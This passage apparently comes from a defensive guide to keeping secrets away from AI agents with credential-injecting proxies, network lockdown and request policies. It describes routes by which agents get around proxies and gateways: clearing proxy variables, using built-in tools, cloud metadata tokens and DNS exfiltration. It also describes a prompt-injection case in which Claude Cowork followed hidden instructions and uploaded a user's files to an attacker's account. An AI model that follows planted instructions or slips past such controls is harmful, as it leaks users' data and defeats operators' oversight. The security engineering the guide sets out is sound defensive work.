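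A login signature is useful only for the connection it was made for, but a commit signature is permanent, and anyone who checks it later will attribute the commit to the key's owner. An agent should sign with a key that identifies it as an agent, so that its commits are not mistaken for the developer's.

The alternative is a broker that runs the remote command itself. The workload requests a particular command on a particular server, and the broker logs in with the key, runs the command if policy permits it, and returns the output. Jin and colleagues chose this design for CapSeal because a workload with a forwarded agent would "still hold a powerful ambient channel". They also argue that limits on what a signing service will sign are hard to enforce, since the service would have to track what each signature is for.

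The broker gives much tighter control but is less compatible. Interactive sessions, tunnels and file synchronisation all need a live SSH connection, and someone has to define each command the broker will run. The broker makes sense for a few routine operations on servers, such as restarting a service. For Git, the simplest solution is often to use HTTPS instead of SSH. GitHub accepts the same pushes over HTTPS, and the proxy can then add the token and identify the repository.

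### Database and registry logins

A database client logs in once when it opens a connection, then sends queries over that connection for minutes or hours. PostgreSQL's default login method has the client prove that it knows the password without sending it, so the proxy has no password to replace. The proxy instead has to accept a login from the client with a dummy password, log in to the database itself with the real one, and then pass data between the two.

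hoophq's *Cloak*, a small open-source program for developers' own machines, does this for PostgreSQL. Its import command finds the database address and password in a project's `.env` file, moves them to the operating system's keychain and writes in their place a fake address that points to the proxy on the same computer. The import also backs up the original file, and that backup has to go somewhere the agent can't read. hoophq is frank that the program "protects the credential, not the access", and recommends running the agent in a sandbox as well.

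A proxy needs a separate implementation for each database protocol. Aembit's *Integrate through Agent Proxy* lists password logins for MySQL, PostgreSQL, Amazon Redshift and Redis. For any other database, the operator has to find a different product or put it behind a small web service that offers only the queries the task needs.

Once the proxy has logged in, the workload has an ordinary database session and can run any query the account permits. In PostgreSQL this includes changing the account's own password, so a workload could replace a password it cannot read with one it knows. The new password is useless if the database accepts connections only from the proxy, which is a good reason to configure the firewall that way. The proxy must also be able to close sessions, because changing a password does not disconnect clients already logged in.

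Container registries use HTTP, but they also have a login exchange. The client sends a username and password to the login server that the registry names, receives a token, and repeats its original request with the token. Docker's proxy supplies the stored password at the login step, so the password stays on the host. However, the token in the reply is a new secret, and if the proxy passes it through, the workload holds a bearer token, though normally a short-lived one that covers only the repository and actions the client asked for.

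By default, Docker uses a stored registry password only to fetch the images and kits it builds sandboxes from, and the workload has no access to it. The operator can make the password available to one sandbox or to all new ones, but this is necessary only for agents that build and publish images or pull private ones while running. An agent that can publish an image can change what other people's servers run, so an agent that only downloads images should have a read-only credential.

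### Query strings and client certificates

Some older APIs take the key in the query string. Aembit's proxy can set a named parameter, much as it would set a header. The proxy should log the URL as it was before the key was added. The greater difficulty is that services may repeat the URL in their responses. A link to the next page of results may contain the full URL of the current page, including the key, and so may a redirect. It is worth searching these responses for known secrets, because the proxy has the exact strings to search for. Many services that accept a key in the URL also accept it in a header, and the operator should use the header when both are available.

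A client with a certificate proves during the TLS handshake, before it sends any request, that it holds the matching private key. Its signature covers that particular handshake, so a proxy cannot reuse it on another connection. But a proxy that intercepts TLS opens its own connection to the service and can present the certificate there, so the workload needs neither the certificate nor the key. If the workload's software refuses to start without a certificate, it can be given a self-signed one that grants no access. If the proxy does not intercept TLS, the workload has to hold the real key.

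### Programs that reject the proxy's certificate

Many programs that seem to pin certificates reject the proxy only because their own list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs) doesn't include the proxy's. Java and Node.js, for example, normally use their own lists instead of the operating system's. The operator can add the proxy's CA to Node.js through the environment variable NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS, or import it into Java's certificate store. Turning off certificate checks would also remove the error, but the program would then accept any server.

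If the program really pins certificates, the operator can look for another client. For example, a vendor's command-line tool may pin, but the agent could call the vendor's API directly with any ordinary HTTP library. A gateway address or a purpose-built tool outside the sandbox may also work. When none of these is available, the proxy can only forward the encrypted connection, so the program needs a real credential.

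### When the workload has to hold a secret

A workload that must hold a real credential should have one with few permissions and a short lifetime. In one approach described by Cloudflare, the platform gives the workload an identity token, which the workload exchanges for a very short-lived access token. The operator can invalidate the identity token when the task ends. Many services don't accept such tokens, so a platform often has to build the exchange itself. OAuth's Token Exchange standard covers exchanges of this kind. The identity company Keycard says it uses the standard to narrow an agent's access each time one agent delegates to another, with tokens that expire at the end of the session, according to Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*.

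WorkOS, which sells authentication software, doubts that any of this helps as much as people expect. OAuth permissions tend to cover whole products, so a token that can read one repository can generally read every repository its user can see. An attacker who gets one token can usually get the next one the same way. A workload that refreshes its own token also holds the refresh token, which is more useful to an attacker.

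How far the first objection applies depends on the service. GitHub, for example, issues tokens limited to selected repositories, including app tokens that expire after an hour. The second objection is correct for as long as the attacker controls the workload. A short lifetime mainly protects against a token that turns up later in a log or a snapshot, and against an attacker who loses access when the sandbox shuts down. The last objection can be met by having a component outside the sandbox keep the refresh token and deliver only access tokens. The fallback limits the damage from a leak but doesn't prevent one, so injection remains the better choice wherever it works.

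| Credential | What the proxy or broker does | What the workload can still do | Fallback if injection is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS keys | Removes the placeholder signature and signs again | Make any AWS call that the key and the proxy's rules allow | Temporary keys for a role limited to the task |
| OAuth tokens | Replaces tokens in replies with placeholders and restores them in requests | Call the API within the token's scope | An access token without its refresh token |
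| SSH key | Passes signature requests to an SSH agent outside the sandbox, or runs the command itself | Log in and sign commits; with a broker, run approved commands only | A short-lived SSH certificate, or a key valid for one repository |
| Database password | Completes the login and relays the session | Run any query the account permits | A temporary account with access to only the tables needed |
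| Registry password | Supplies the password at the login step | Download images, or publish them if the account allows it | A short-lived, download-only token for one repository |
| API key in the web address | Sets the query parameter | Call the API, and read the key if an unfiltered reply repeats the address | A separate key with few permissions and a low usage limit |
| Client certificate | Presents the certificate on its own connection | Make any request the service allows that identity | A certificate that expires within hours |
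| Any credential in a program that pins | Forwards the connection without reading it | Read, leak and use the credential | A short-lived token with only the scope the program needs |

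## Placing the proxy so that no request avoids it and no other copy of the secret remains

Replacing a token with a placeholder achieves little unless the operator also prevents the workload from reading the proxy's memory, sending requests around the proxy, and finding the same token in a file. How well the proxy's memory is protected depends on where the proxy runs and what separates it from the workload.

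### Where the proxy can run

The simplest place for the proxy is the machine the agent already uses. Infisical has a local mode in which one command starts the proxy and the agent together, using the developer's own login to the secret store. If both ran under the same user account with nothing between them, the agent could read the proxy's files, and probably the saved login too, so Infisical puts the agent in a sandbox. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that a vault on the agent's own host "hasn't protected the secret, only moved it". That is true without a sandbox, but with one, an intruder has to break out before reaching the secret. Some sandboxes are much harder to break out of than others. The lightest sandbox described in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* uses restrictions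 built into the operating system and barely slows the agent, but the agent still shares a kernel with the host, so a kernel flaw could let it out.

In Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, the proxy is often a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod (a group of containers that share a network address). To read the sidecar's secrets, an intruder has to break out of the agent's container or find a configuration mistake, such as a pod that gives both containers the secret. Avoiding the sidecar is much easier. Istio is software that manages traffic between services, often through sidecar proxies. Its *Security Best Practices* warns of a "minimal security boundary" between an application and its sidecar. The application may be able to remove the rules that redirect its traffic, or stop the sidecar. An agent can also reach any port the sidecar opens on localhost, including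 a management port, so the operator should disable that port or require authentication on it.

A proxy in a separate container with its own network address is harder to bypass. GitHub uses this arrangement for agents in its automation service, GitHub Actions. One trusted container runs the firewall, another runs the API proxy and holds the tokens for the model's API, and a third manages MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through a common protocol). According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, an attacker can break this isolation only through a flaw in the firewall, the MCP gateway, the container runtime, the kernel, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or the hardware. The list omits the API proxy, although a flaw in it could expose the model token directly.

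Docker Sandboxes use a stronger barrier. Each agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the proxy runs on the host. Docker gives the agent administrator rights inside the microVM, so the protection depends on the microVM's boundary. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in which a Firecracker microVM has no external network interface and reaches the proxy only through vsock, a direct channel to the host.

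An intruder may not need to break the hypervisor if the developer runs what the agent wrote. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that an agent with write access to the project directory can change Git hooks and build files, which run on the host with the developer's rights the next time the developer commits or builds. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a private copy, and nothing reaches the host's repository until the developer fetches and merges it. Local MCP servers registered with Docker's gateway also run on the host, outside the microVM, so a flaw in one could let an intruder escape.

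The proxy can also run on a different machine, as a network service. An intruder who takes over the agent's whole machine still has to exploit the proxy's software or get into the account that manages it to get the secrets. This is the best arrangement for a large fleet, but one flaw in a shared proxy can expose every workload's secrets, and the proxy has to identify its callers reliably. For a single developer, running the proxy on the host and the agent in a microVM gives good protection with less to maintain.

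### A four-layer deployment

Maiti's sidecar design runs the healthcare company's agents in gVisor, a sandbox that handles a program's system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. The sidecar holds the keys for Anthropic, GitHub, Google Cloud and the project tracker Linear, and gets them from Kubernetes Secrets, the cluster's built-in store. The agent sends model requests to `localhost:8443`, where the sidecar adds the key and forwards them. The sidecar also limits the rate, size and destination of requests.

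A network policy gives each type of agent its own list of destinations. Research and development agents can reach Anthropic, GitHub and Linear, while operations agents can reach Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. The remaining layer labels outside content in the model's input as untrusted and adds a rule against following instructions in it. Maiti calls this the most brittle of the four layers, because it depends on the model's compliance.

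According to Maiti, gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new TCP connection, which is negligible next to the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds a model takes to answer, and makes sequential file reads 20–40% slower. These figures don't include the sidecar, and Maiti doesn't explain how they were obtained. According to Anthropic's guide, programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower under gVisor. Installing packages and compiling code often involve thousands of small files, so a coding agent could slow down far more than Maiti's figures suggest.

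The paper presents the architecture as deployed, but when describing the fleet it calls the Kubernetes version the "current migration target", and the newest machine image it describes still stored credentials in `.env` files. The paper is therefore better evidence for how to combine the layers than for how well they work.

The design also leaves the agent a way around the proxy. A standard Kubernetes network policy applies to the whole pod, so if the sidecar can reach api.github.com, the agent's container can too. An agent that connects directly gets no token from the proxy, but it could use one that an attacker planted in its instructions. The proxy would neither replace that token nor log the request. gVisor does not prevent this, because it normally runs all of a pod's containers in one sandbox.

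The operator can close the gap by giving the proxy its own pod, in a separate namespace (a named division of the cluster), and allowing the agents to contact nothing else:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agents-to-proxy-only
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
    - to:
        - namespaceSelector:
            matchLabels:
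              kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress-proxy
          podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              app: credential-proxy
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 8443
```

The empty `podSelector` covers every pod in the agents' namespace. The policy also blocks DNS, the system that translates host names into IP addresses, so the agents must reach the proxy at a fixed IP address. Kubernetes network policies only add permissions, so a looser policy in the same namespace would reopen the direct route. They have no effect if the cluster's network plugin doesn't enforce them. By default, Kubernetes also mounts its own API token in the agents' pods. The operator should turn this off, because the token may let the agents read Secrets.

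### Making the route compulsory

The HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY variables specify a proxy, but programs don't have to use it. Anthropic notes that Node.js's `fetch()` ignores the variables by default, although versions from 24 onwards have a setting that changes this. The setting helps with programs that aren't trying to avoid the proxy, but a hostile program, or an agent trying to get past an error, can clear the variables and connect directly.

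The network therefore has to deny all egress by default and allow only traffic to the proxy. For a container on a single machine, Anthropic recommends Docker's `--network none` option with a Unix socket that connects the container to a proxy on the host. Direct connections and DNS lookups inside the container then fail regardless of a program's settings. In a cloud, the operator can put the agents in a private subnet without an internet gateway and use firewall rules to block all traffic except to the proxy.

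Transparent redirection keeps programs working when they ignore the proxy variables. GitHub Next's *Security Architecture* describes this method in an early version of the research group's agent firewall. Rules in the agent's container redirect traffic on ports 80 and 443 to the proxy, even if the agent sets `NO_PROXY=*`, which would normally tell programs to connect directly. The host's firewall drops nearly everything else, so if the redirection rules fail to load, the agent loses its connection instead of gaining a direct one. The host's rules also cover any containers the agent starts. In the current version, the set-up process drops its permission to change firewall rules before it launches the agent.

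Redirection is not enough without that second barrier. Istio's sidecars redirect only TCP, so UDP and ICMP traffic bypasses them, and its *Security Model* does not guarantee that outgoing traffic reaches the proxy. Istio's remedy is a separate egress gateway, with a network policy that blocks every other route. Docker disables outgoing UDP by default and blocks ICMP.

A redirected request may also reach its destination without a credential. Docker has a forward proxy for programs that follow the proxy settings and a transparent one for those that don't. Both enforce the network policy, but only the forward proxy injects credentials. A program that ignores the settings can therefore reach GitHub and get an authentication error. If the program supplies its own token, the transparent proxy presumably leaves it in place. The software company LangChain avoids this difference in its LangSmith sandboxes.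 *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a proxy on the sandbox's outbound path that injects credentials without relying on the HTTP_PROXY setting.

### Host names and metadata addresses

DNS can carry data out of a sandbox, because a program can put the data in the name it looks up. GitHub Next lets agents query only approved DNS servers, by default Google's. This blocks direct queries to an attacker's server, but a public DNS server forwards queries about a domain to servers chosen by the domain's owner, so the data can still reach an attacker who owns the domain. A resolver that answers only for permitted names is a better control. Docker's sandboxes have an internal resolver that enforces the network policy. With an explicit proxy, the workload needs no outside DNS, because the proxy looks up the host name.

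Leaving lookups to the proxy also keeps the firewall rules simple. Maiti points out that large services keep changing their IP addresses, so an operator who lists addresses has to update them regularly or use a policy controller that supports host names. Address lists are also less precise, since with shared hosting one address may serve many unrelated sites. If the firewall allows traffic only to the proxy, the firewall rules rarely change, and the proxy can apply the allowlist by host name.

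On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, a workload may also be able to get credentials from a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which is reachable only from inside the machine. If the machine has a cloud identity attached, the service can give the workload a temporary token for that identity without a password. The proxy cannot hide this token because it never held it. Depending on the identity's permissions, the workload might even be able to use the token to read the secret store.

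The operator should block the workload from the whole 169.254.0.0/16 range, because some of Amazon's container services issue credentials from addresses in it other than the metadata address. The operator should block the IPv6 equivalents too. The workload's machine should have no cloud identity, or one with almost no permissions, in case the block fails. Maiti's design lets security audit agents reach Google's metadata address. Those agents already have SSH access to the whole fleet, so it would be safer for the proxy to obtain any cloud token they need.

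The proxy must apply the same block to the requests it forwards. Otherwise a workload could ask the proxy to fetch the metadata address, and the reply would contain credentials for the proxy's own machine. Anyone can register a name that points to 169.254.169.254, so the proxy has to look up the name, check the resulting IP address, and then connect to that same address. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes a gateway from the security company Tuskira that always blocks the metadata address and by default blocks private and loopback addresses. The gateway's demonstration configuration allows connections to the host and the loopback range, and Tuskira tells users to remove those exceptions on any shared system.

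### Copies left behind

Most teams add a proxy to machines that have held secrets for years. The keys that Maiti's audit found in shell files, for example, would still work after someone installed a sidecar.

| Where a copy survives | How it got there | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Project directory | Developers keep keys in `.env`, `.npmrc` or old commits | Give the sandbox only the source files it needs |
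| Home directory | Cloud, Git, Docker and Kubernetes tools save logins there | Give the sandbox an empty home directory |
| Shell history and process arguments | Someone typed the secret as part of a command | Enter it at a prompt or through standard input |
| Environment of a running process | A start-up script exported the key | Start the sandbox with a clean environment and placeholders |
| Logs and caches | A tool printed or saved the secret | Keep them outside the sandbox and delete old ones |
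| Snapshots and templates | Someone signed in before saving the image | Build images in a sandbox that never held a secret |

Read-only access does not protect these copies. Docker's clone mode mounts the whole original repository read-only, including files that Git ignores, so the agent cannot change the repository but can still read `.env`. When Docker mounts a directory directly, a hard link (a second name for the same file) can also give the agent a file from outside the project, because Docker applies its access rules only to the path inside the project.

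Coding agents also need compilers and other tools from the host, which makes an empty sandbox impractical for some teams. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes mounting the host's file system read-only, covering selected paths with empty temporary directories, and confining the agent to the result. This protects secrets only if the empty directories cover every path that contains one. GitHub's architecture documentation describes a version in which the host's home directory is writable. Many tools save their credentials there, so that directory needs particular care.

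Storing the secret in the proxy can leave copies elsewhere. Docker warns that a secret passed with `--value` or `--token` ends up in the shell history and the process arguments. Writing `--value "$API_KEY"` keeps the secret out of the history, but the shell substitutes the real value before starting the command, so other programs may still see it in the process list. Docker's `import` command reads keys from the developer's environment variables, and the lines that set those variables remain in the shell files until the developer deletes them.

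On Linux machines without a keyring, such as many servers, Docker stores secrets in a file under the user's configuration directory. File permissions protect the file, but any program running as that user can read it. This is tolerable while the microVM cannot access the directory, but not safe if the developer mounts the home directory in a sandbox or runs another agent directly on the host. Docker prints a notice when it stores a secret this way, but the notice is easy to miss in an automated installation.

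A few settings deliberately expose a secret or allow access to it. OAuth `passthrough` sends the real tokens into the sandbox, and an API key set by hand inside the sandbox is readable there regardless of the proxy. Docker also makes service secrets available to all local sandboxes unless the operator chooses one, so the other sandboxes can use a secret even though they can't read its value.

Searching for old copies is worthwhile but never complete. The most reliable remedy is to create a new key, enter it directly into the proxy's store, move the workloads over and then revoke the old key, which makes any copy the search missed useless.

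### Tools that bypass the gateway

An agent can also avoid a gateway by using a different tool. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate host that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left the programs' own shell, file and web tools enabled alongside the gateway. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

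Kodathala proposes three mitigations. The weakest is a conformance check, a command-line program that scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. It catches honest mistakes before deployment but cannot restrain a running agent. A stronger measure is to put the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. A built-in tool may still run there, but it can do little outside the sandbox. Kodathala ranks a credential broker as the strongest. Secrets exist only on the gateway, which replaces named placeholders with real values after authorising the call, so a tool that avoids the gateway has no secret to use.

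The ranking makes sense if the aim is to protect secrets. However, a broker alone does not stop the agent from sending private files to a site that requires no login, and it fails if an old key is still on disk. It also needs the locked network. The conformance check takes little effort and is worth adding to both. None of the four research questions in Kodathala's evaluation covers these mitigations, so only argument supports the ranking.

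### Protecting the proxy

A proxy removes secrets from many workloads and collects them in one place. Kodathala acknowledges that a fully compromised gateway host defeats the design. The proxy should therefore have read access only to the secrets its own workloads use, through an identity that the platform supplies rather than an administrator's login to the whole store. It should run on a machine with little other software, and its crash dumps need protection because they can contain secrets from memory.

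Patching matters more than usual because the proxy processes input from workloads that may be hostile, but an update can itself contain malicious code. Anthropic's guide lists LiteLLM, a gateway for model APIs, among the programs that can inject credentials. Kodathala cites a report that attackers published backdoored builds of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main Python package site, where users downloaded them about 47,000 times in three hours. Installing such a build on a proxy would expose its secrets to hostile code. Operators should pin the exact version, verify each new release before deploying it, and keep a quick procedure for urgent security fixes.

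A proxy that serves several customers or teams has to keep their secrets apart. Running one proxy per tenant is the most dependable way to do this, because a flaw in one proxy then exposes only that tenant's secrets. A shared proxy should choose the secret by workload identity and never by a name that the workload supplies. Tuskira's gateway shows the risk of trusting a name from the caller. Each gateway key can be tied to a profile that lists the permitted tools, but a caller whose key has no profile can name any profile in a request header. Cached credentials need the same separation, so the cache must record each token's workload or user as well as its host.

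Even a correct identity check identifies only the sandbox, not which program inside it sent the request. GitHub warns that its API proxy does not authenticate separate programs inside the agent's container, so a malicious package there can use the model's API just as the agent can. Code that should have less access needs its own sandbox.

The proxy should refuse requests when it cannot load its policy or obtain the secret. LangSmith's proxy can get credentials from a service the operator runs, and it rejects the workload's request if that service fails or returns a malformed reply. Infisical forwards the original request in such cases, which would let through a token an attacker had supplied. A missing policy is more dangerous, because a proxy that treated it as permission would add credentials to requests the operator meant to block.

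If every request is refused when the proxy fails, one failure can stop every agent, and operators under pressure may open a direct route and forget to close it. Running two copies of the proxy makes this less likely. During a short outage of the secret store, the proxy can keep using cached secrets for a fixed time, provided it still has a valid policy. New rules may not apply to connections that are already open. Istio warns of this for network policies and recommends restarting its proxies so that the new rules apply to all traffic.

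## Limiting what a workload can do with a secret it cannot read

Once the operator has locked the network and revoked the old keys, the workload can use the GitHub token only by sending requests through the proxy. An agent that misreads its task, or follows an instruction planted in a bug report, can still have the proxy authenticate a request to close a colleague's pull request or merge untested code. Thakker told Help Net Security that a proxy is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions" if it attaches credentials to anything an agent sends.

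### The compiler and the billing file

The term dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of one of its compilers could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there. SYSX also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

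The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the company and the user, but could not tell the operating system which it was using for a given file. The first fix was a system call that let a program choose between its authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler one for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file cannot provide one for it.

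A credential-injecting proxy also attaches the operator's token to requests that the workload chooses. Workload identity shows which sandbox sent a request, but not whether the request originated with the user or with a web page the agent had read. The agent can't reliably tell either, because it reads the user's instructions and the web page in the same context. The operator therefore has to limit what any request from that workload can do, so that a hijacked agent can do little beyond what its task requires.

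### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved host

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user selects, while credentials stay in the host's keychain. Its egress allowlist included api.anthropic.com because the product needs Anthropic's API to work.

Anthropic learned from an outside report that this entry was enough to get files out. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through Anthropic's Files API with the attacker's key. The sandbox worked as designed. Its egress proxy found the destination on the allowlist and let the request through, so the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

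Hiding the user's credentials could not have prevented this, because the attacker supplied their own credential. Claude misused its access to the user's files.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests carrying the session token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check runs in the virtual machine rather than on Anthropic's servers because a Cowork request looks the same there as a request from any other client. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the virtual machine could probably make the same check, and would be harder for hostile code in the virtual machine to tamper with.

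Overwriting the authentication header would also have prevented the attacker's key from being used. But rejecting the request is better when the workload has no reason to send a different key, because the log then shows an attempted misuse instead of an ordinary upload.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of every function available through that host. It had thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could contact, but allowing api.anthropic.com had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. If the token permits, allowing api.github.com lets a workload, for example, create a public repository, add an SSH key to an account or invite an outsider to a private repository.

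### Identity and provider permissions

Limiting what a workload can do with a token starts with the account behind it. Docker's proxy, for example, can use the token from the developer's own GitHub login, which gives the agent all of that login's access. Thakker would rule out borrowing a person's login. An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, should have its own identity with permissions for that job. An agent working for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should name the person too, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to.

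Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes how one product does this for Kubernetes and AWS. For Kubernetes, the proxy uses tokens that last 60 seconds and adds headers that make each request run under the agent's own name and team. For AWS, it obtains temporary credentials tagged with the agent, organisation and project, so Amazon's activity log shows which agent made each request, even when agents share a role. Such a proxy must remove any identity headers the workload supplies, or the workload could make requests under a different name.

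Separate identities take work to create and maintain, and some services offer only one key per organisation. Tasks that depended on a developer's wider access, such as a build that downloads a private package from another repository, will also fail.

On GitHub, the usual identity for software is a GitHub App, which an organisation installs with chosen permissions. The proxy keeps the app's private key and uses it to request a token for the task. For an agent that fixes bugs in the billing repository, the request body is:

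```json
{
  "repositories": ["billing"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

According to GitHub, the resulting token cannot have more access than the organisation granted the app. The `repositories` and `permissions` fields are both optional. Without `repositories`, the token covers every repository the app can access, and without `permissions`, it has all of the app's permissions.

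Even this token allows more than the task needs. The agent needs write access to contents to push its branch, but the same permission lets it merge pull requests and change files on other branches. *PAT tokens unable to add to merge a PR*, a bug report by mhemmings about GitHub's command-line tool, describes a token that could approve pull requests but could not set one to merge automatically until it also had read and write access to contents. The pull request permission is broad too, since a token that can write to pull requests can also edit them, close them and change the branch they will merge into, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*.

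Thakker's command policy for coding agents lets an agent commit to its own branch and open a pull request, but not merge one. GitHub's token permissions cannot enforce this limit, because pushing and merging require the same permission. The operator can enforce it with a proxy rule or with branch protection, a GitHub setting that can require a review before changes reach a named branch. Thakker prefers to put such limits in the version control system, where they still hold if the agent gets around the command policy.

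### Rules on method and path

A web request has a method, such as GET for reading or POST for creating, and a path that identifies the resource. In GitHub's main API, opening a pull request is a POST to `/pulls`, editing or closing one is a PATCH to `/pulls/{number}`, and merging one is a PUT to `/pulls/{number}/merge`. A proxy can therefore separate actions that GitHub's permissions combine. This policy for the bug-fixing agent is in an invented notation:

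```yaml
workload: billing-fixer
default: refuse
rules:
  - allow: GET api.github.com /repos/example-org/billing/**
  - allow: POST api.github.com /repos/example-org/billing/pulls
    body_fields: [title, head, base, body, draft]
    base: main
    max_body_bytes: 65536
    limit: 5 per hour
  - ask: PUT api.github.com /repos/example-org/billing/pulls/*/merge
  - allow: GET github.com /example-org/billing.git/info/refs
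  - allow: POST github.com /example-org/billing.git/git-upload-pack
  - allow: POST github.com /example-org/billing.git/git-receive-pack
expires: 4 hours after start
```

Refusing requests by default matters most, because GitHub often provides several ways to do the same thing. For instance, the API can merge two branches without a pull request or move a branch to a different commit. Pull requests also count as issues, so an agent can change their labels and assignees through the `/issues` paths. Blocking only the merge path would miss these alternatives, but a default refusal covers them. It also stops one agent from approving another's pull request.

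The last three rules are for Git, which path rules can't fully control. Git downloads code with a POST to `git-upload-pack`, so a policy that allowed only GET requests would break cloning. It uploads code with a POST to `git-receive-pack`, and the branch name is in the body in Git's own format. Unless the proxy can read that format, it can't distinguish a push to the agent's branch from a push to main, so the operator also needs branch protection, which can.

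GitHub's other API, GraphQL, causes a similar problem. GraphQL requests are normally POSTs to `/graphql`, with the action named in the body. GitHub's command-line tool opens pull requests this way, so `gh pr create` fails under the policy above. Allowing `/graphql` would fix the command but also give the agent a way to merge. The simplest solution is to have the agent use the main API through the same tool's `gh api` command. The operator could instead write a handler that reads GraphQL, but this takes care because one request can contain several actions.

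Path rules also fail if the proxy and the service interpret a path differently. GitHub ignores case in owner and repository names, so a rule that refuses requests to `/example-org/billing` could miss `/Example-Org/Billing`. With an allow rule, the same mismatch only causes an unnecessary refusal. Encoded characters and `..` segments can also be interpreted differently. The proxy should convert each path to a standard form, check it, and forward the converted path.

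Rules of this kind will at first break requests that nobody predicted. An operator can run ordinary tasks on a test repository, log what the policy would have refused, and correct the rules before enforcing them. Once the rules are enforced, each refusal should name the rule responsible, so that the agent is less likely to look for a workaround.

When agents work through named tools, the operator can write rules about tools instead of paths. Help Net Security describes a gateway from Tuskira that checks on every call whether the agent's profile permits the tool. This check is needed even if forbidden tools are hidden from the agent's list, because an injected instruction can name a tool the agent was never shown. A rule that permits "create pull request" is easier to review than a path pattern, but it covers only calls that go through the gateway.

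### Limits on body, rate and volume

Rules on the body restrict what the agent can send in an otherwise allowed request. The example policy accepts five fields, requires main as the target branch and caps the size. The cap reduces how much private data the agent can paste into a description, but small secrets still fit. The proxy should also rebuild the JSON from what it parsed instead of forwarding the original bytes, because the proxy and GitHub might read different values if a field appears twice. Body rules break more often than path rules because a client may send an optional field that the operator left out of the policy.

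Rate limits address harm from repeated requests. In Thakker's costliest agent incident of the year, agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. Each request may have been valid on its own. His policy ends a session when it reaches a cap on spending or running time. Enforcing a cap on model spending requires an estimated cost for each model call, which Tuskira's gateway records.

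A volume limit caps the bytes or records an agent can transfer. It stops an agent from copying a whole customer database in an hour, but not from sending out a few records a day. Rate and volume limits should apply to the workload identity, since a workload could otherwise get a larger allowance by starting more processes or connections.

Limits can also interrupt a task halfway. An agent might push its branch and then have no requests left to open the pull request. When a client reaches its limit, the proxy should return status 429 (Too Many Requests) and include when the client can try again. An operator can set the first limits at several times a task's normal use, because runaway agents usually far exceed that.

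### Approval and expiry

Some actions, such as merging, deploying or deleting data, are allowed but could do serious damage if they go wrong. Thakker's policy requires a person's approval for anything that changes shared infrastructure or data. Since users of Claude Code approved nearly every prompt, this works only if prompts are rare. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Anthropic also says that people who can't read shell commands should have a fixed boundary instead of having to judge the commands. A merge request should therefore go to a maintainer of the repository, who may not be the person who started the agent.

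The approval prompt should show the request itself, including the repository, pull request and commit, and should not rely on the agent's explanation, which an injected instruction may have shaped. Each approval should cover one request and expire within minutes. Approval of a merge must also cover a specific commit, because the agent could push new code after a person has approved the old code. The proxy should require the optional `sha` field in GitHub's merge call, which makes the call fail if the branch has changed.

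Waiting for approval stalls overnight work, and many clients time out after a minute or two. The proxy can refuse the first attempt with a message that approval is pending, then accept a retry once someone has approved the request. It may be simpler for the proxy to refuse merges and leave them to GitHub's normal review.

Thakker goes further and would require approval for any consequential action, or for sending data out, once an agent has read untrusted content. This suits a support agent that reads customers' emails. A coding agent reads outside packages and bug reports within minutes of starting, so nearly everything it did afterwards would need approval, and users would soon stop reading the approval requests.

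The last control is expiry. GitHub's token lasts an hour, but the proxy can renew it indefinitely, so the workload keeps its access until the proxy's rule expires. The rule needs its own end time, and a component outside the sandbox should decide whether to extend it. Cowork's session token works this way, since Anthropic can revoke it without revoking the user's own access. Lens says a policy change immediately stops its proxy from injecting a credential.

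Expiry mostly breaks long tasks, which can fail shortly before they finish. It also does not undo earlier actions. If an agent used its access to add an SSH key or schedule a job, that key or job may outlast the session, so rules should block such requests from the start.

### CapSeal

CapSeal, by Jin and colleagues, applies most of these controls in a stricter design that resembles Hardy's capabilities. An ordinary proxy receives a complete request and decides whether to add a secret. In CapSeal, the agent must first get permission for a particular kind of action, and a trusted program called the broker then performs the action.

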